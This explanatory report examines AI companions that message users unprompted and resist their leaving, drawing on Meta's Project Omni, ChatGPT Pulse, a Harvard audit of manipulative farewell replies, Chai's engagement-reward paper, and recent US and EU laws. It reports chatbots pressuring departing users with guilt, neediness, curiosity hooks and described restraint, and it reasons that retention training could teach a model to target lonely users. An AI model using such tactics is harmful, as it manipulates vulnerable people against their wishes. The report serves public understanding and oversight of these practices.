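In ARMMAN's programme, an algorithm chose which women to phone and a health worker decided what to say. AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends, partners or confidants, can do both. Some companions and assistants now message people who haven't opened the app.

The outreach policies at Douyin and Aampe use existing material, such as videos or marketers' greetings and offers. A language model can write a new message for each person, so it has far more ways to get a reply, including some that no marketer would have approved. It can also use what the person has told it. Suppose a woman mentioned that she has nobody to talk to on Sundays. A notification system would have, at most, a record that she often opens the app that day, but a companion with a memory can ask her on Sunday morning whether she is lonely, then use her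 answer in the next message.

These records can be very personal. Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that many users gave highly personal details, and that real names, phone numbers and email addresses turned up more often than in similar work for other companies (reported in Fortune, 2025).

### Meta's Project Omni

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to send unprompted messages. The chatbots are characters that users create in Meta's AI Studio and that people can talk to on its apps. The report drew on guidelines from Alignerr, which supplies reviewers for AI training and called the work "Project Omni". According to the guidelines, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve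 re-engagement and user retention". In one sample message, a film-themed character asks whether the user has found any new soundtracks and offers to recommend something for the next movie night.

The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* describes the limits on these messages. A chatbot may write first only to someone who has sent at least five messages within 14 days. It may send one follow-up and must stop if the person doesn't reply. Reviewers check that the messages are friendly, relevant and true to the character. The chatbots should also avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user has brought them up. That exception could matter a good deal, because it allows chatbots to send emotional messages to the people who have confided in them most.

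SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that Meta confirmed the test. A spokesperson told Business Insider that a chatbot would follow up only after the user had started a conversation, and would not write again if the user ignored the follow-up. Meta declined to say which of the features were already public. The reports establish the test's purpose and rules, but not how many people got messages or whether the messages brought anyone back.

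The five-message threshold keeps a chatbot from messaging people who have shown no interest in it. It also selects people who were fairly likely to return anyway, so Meta would need a holdout group of eligible users to measure the messages' effect.

Limiting the chatbot to one unanswered follow-up is a courtesy to users, but it could distort the response rate. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible, of whom 300 answer every message and 700 answer none. In the first round, 30% respond. The rule then excludes the 700 unless they start talking to the chatbot again. If none do, the second round goes only to the other 300 and has a response rate of 100%, even if the messages are identical. Dividing by the original 1,000 people each time would keep the figure at 30%.

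Meta has a commercial reason to want more conversations. It expected revenue of $2–3 billion from generative AI in 2025, and SiliconANGLE points out that people who spend longer on Meta's platforms are worth more to advertisers. Holger Mueller, an analyst SiliconANGLE quoted, thought that unprompted messages could be very powerful if Meta got their quality, frequency and relevance right, but that people might find them annoying and intrusive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has presented chatbots as a partial answer to loneliness.

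### From ChatGPT Pulse to scheduled tasks

OpenAI's first attempt at an assistant that contacts users first was a daily briefing called ChatGPT Pulse, described in Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). It launched in September 2025 for some paying customers and gave them five to ten cards each day on topics related to their past conversations.

According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, ChatGPT did research overnight and delivered the results in the morning. Someone who had asked about an urban garden and liked tomatoes might get advice on which variety to plant. To choose topics, Pulse drew on ChatGPT's memory, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, requests from the user, current news and any connected apps. Pulse required memory to be on, and users could turn Pulse off at any time.

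OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 and moved daily briefings into scheduled tasks. Users now have to ask for a briefing and can choose what it covers. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reports that they can also have ChatGPT monitor the web or their connected apps. According to a July release note from OpenAI, tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule or start in response to an event. OpenAI said it made the change because proactive help is most useful when it is personalised, leads to action and stays under the user's control.

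People choose to receive messages from scheduled tasks, so a policy has little room to select the users who are easiest to bring back. The assistant still decides what the messages include. If OpenAI trained it on ratings of the briefings, it might learn to include whatever pleased people most, much as approval signals probably encouraged flattery in GPT-4o. There is no evidence that this happened with Pulse.

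There is a strong practical case for assistants messaging users first. Someone waiting for a visa appointment can't know when to look, so an alert saves them from checking every hour. But return visits would be a poor measure of that benefit, because a user who reads that their appointment has moved to three o'clock has no need to open the app, whereas a vaguer message might have made them open it.

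### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School study, tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. A person who says goodbye has made it clear that they want to stop, so anything that keeps them talking is easier to recognise as pressure.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. People were most likely to say goodbye in the longest conversations, where the share rose above half.

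For the main audit, GPT-4o played the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with the companion, then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified every reply by hand, 200 from each app.

On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) contained emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none in 200 replies. It focuses on mental health, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. The figure of "nearly half" in the paper's closing discussion is too high according to the paper's own data.

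The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm. A few replies ignored the user's goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell when told to, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 different people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they were to stop using it. The table shows the average results from both experiments.

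| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

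All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Promising one more thing worked best, with about 16 times as many messages by these averages, although the paper's abstract gives "up to 14×". The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, people stayed about 82 seconds longer.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of that reply, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five. Enjoyment explained none of it. A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the neutral reply with a reply promising one more thing, after conversations of five and fifteen minutes. Conversation length made no difference, and people who got the promise expected to enjoy continuing no more than the others did.

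The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Others objected, including one who wrote, "You can't stop me". An operator who measures engagement by messages per conversation would count all of these replies as engagement, even though the people were trying to leave.

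People resented some tactics much more than others. The needy reply raised the intention to quit by 24 points and the one with physical restraint raised it by 28, and both made readers much more inclined to warn others about the app. The hook had no detectable effect on either measure, although readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that selected replies by their effect on retention might therefore remove the most threatening ones and keep the hook, which held people longest.

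These experiments can't establish the effect on actual retention. The researchers told participants to say goodbye after a single session with the chatbot and didn't track whether they would have come back. The data on intention to quit comes from people who had read two lines of dialogue about a fictional app. Someone attached to a companion after a year might react quite differently.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia documented pressure at a later stage, when people try to delete their account. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that Character.AI shows them an automatic message that includes the words "You'll lose everything…the love we shared…and the memories we have together." The researchers found such design features while analysing 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted to chatbots. Some described anxiety when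 they tried to stop, and one repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app. Because the team selected posts about addiction, the study can't show how common these problems are, or how often the message persuades people to keep their account.

De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that his team had earlier found that AI companions made people feel less lonely. He thinks it should be possible, at least in theory, to provide that benefit without the harmful features. Flourish's replies suggest that an app can at least let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

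### Chai's experiments with engagement as a reward

How companion apps come to produce such replies is mostly unknown, because few companies publish their training methods. Chai Research published its methods in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), which reports how each change meant to make its chatbots more engaging affected real users. The models are long out of date, but it is still unusual for a company to disclose what it rewarded and what it gained.

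The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each reply, the chatbot generated four candidates, a much smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. The scores didn't change the chatbot, so the system could select only from what the chatbot already tended to generate.

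The reward model learned from users' behaviour, which is cheaper than asking people for their opinion. In the version that worked best for conversation length, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, all but the last two counted as engaging. A second signal was whether users pressed the button to ask for a different reply, which Irvine and colleagues treated as a sign of dissatisfaction.

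They tested the same chatbot with each of three reward models and without one, giving each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the improvement from each reward model over the chatbot without one. Retention is the share of new users who talked to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
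|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The last figure has a margin of 4.5 points. If 10 in every 100 new users would still have been there on day 30 without the combined reward, the reward raised that number to about 13. The denominator is fixed, so driving away light users can't explain the gain.

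Rewarding longer conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by twice as much. Some of the gain in retention may therefore reflect replies that people found better. The paper doesn't report whether users were happier or lonelier after a month, so its results don't distinguish users who enjoyed coming back from those who found it hard to stay away.

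The rule for labelling replies could also teach a system to keep users from leaving, although Irvine and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose a user writes that her train has arrived. If the chatbot wishes her a good journey, she leaves, and the reply counts as a failure. If it mentions a secret, she may send two more messages to find out what it is, and the reply counts as a success. After enough examples, the reward model could give higher scores to replies that mention secrets when a user is about to leave, even if no engineer asked for this.

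The later audit gives this explanation little support. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them, and only Flourish used none. But Chai may have changed its models and rewards in the two years between the studies, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

The reward model had little information about the user because its input was only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 200 words. Doubling that amount made no detectable difference to conversation length, which suggests that the gains came from replies that suited most users rather than from details about individuals. A more capable model with a lasting memory might make more use of such details.

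### Retention, pressure and targeting

There is strong evidence that companies judge these products by retention. Alignerr's guidelines named retention as an aim, and Irvine and colleagues call it the overall metric that commercial operators often try to optimise. Meta also judged its chatbot characters by how often and how much people engaged with them. This evidence doesn't prove harm, since people also return to products they find useful.

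There is good evidence that some products pressure people who want to leave, but the source of that pressure is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues say it could come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. They talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create the characters on Character.ai. Someone who writes a jealous vampire may want him to object when people leave, and his fans may enjoy it. The account-deletion message is easier to attribute because it is part of the app rather than something a character made up.

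Neither kind of evidence shows that a companion has learned whom to pressure. The audit couldn't have detected this, because the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations to keep earlier chats from affecting the replies, so the companions had only four messages' worth of information about each user. Character.AI's deletion message is automatic, Project Omni used a fixed threshold as far as the reports show, and Chai published only averages across users. The best evidence that training can produce such targeting is still the simulation in which chatbots singled out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies.

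An AI companion would have something to gain from targeting users. The hook made people curious and had no measurable downside, so a policy could use it on everyone. Neediness made the average reader want to quit, so a policy trained on retention would do best to reserve it for the few users who feel responsible for the chatbot and come back. The policy could recognise them from past conversations, for example because they apologised the last time they left.

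Outsiders could test for this in the way suggested for GPT-4o, by sending the same goodbye from two sets of accounts, one with a history of loneliness and apologies and the other with a history of short, cheerful chats. If they collected 200 replies to each set, and about 30% of the replies to one set were manipulative, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 percentage points. For apps that message users first, the testers could leave both sets of accounts idle and record which accounts get messages and what the messages contain.

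As with GPT-4o, only the company could find out whether its training had caused a difference in how the model replies to lonely people. A language model may answer a lonely person more emotionally because people do so in the text it learned from, and some of those replies may be kind.

### What the law restricts

American laws on companion chatbots mainly regulate what operators disclose and how they protect people at risk. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a person. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion partly as a product that remembers earlier sessions and asks unprompted questions about emotions. Asking users whether they feel lonely, unprompted, can therefore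 help bring a product under the law, but the law doesn't forbid it.

California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires similar safeguards against suicide and self-harm, and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a companion more, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

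Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which applies from January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable steps to prevent manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with the chatbot, such as prompting the user to return for companionship or feigning distress when the user wants to leave. The rule would cover some unprompted messages and some of the farewell messages in the Harvard study. Oregon's Senate Bill 1546, also from 2026, contains similar protections for minors. These laws require operators to treat users differently by age, but they don't stop operators from choosing which adults to contact based on how likely they are to answer.

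The European Union's AI Act applies to adults as well. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if the distortion is an effect of the system and not its objective, so a company could not defend itself by saying that a learned policy had found the technique on its own. But both require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

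De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit both the Act's description of manipulation and the US Federal Trade Commission's description of "dark patterns", designs that undermine consumers' autonomy. The comparison to dark patterns is more convincing, because eighty extra seconds of conversation would hardly count as significant harm under the Act, although months of dependence might.

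The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities comes closest to regulating who gets messaged. If a policy learned to send manipulative messages to people with a mental disability because they answered more often, and this seriously harmed them, it could break the law even if each message looked harmless alone. The ban doesn't list loneliness or attachment to a chatbot as vulnerabilities, so a case about them would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulation. In either case, a regulator would need to know who received which messages and how they responded, and only the operator has those records.
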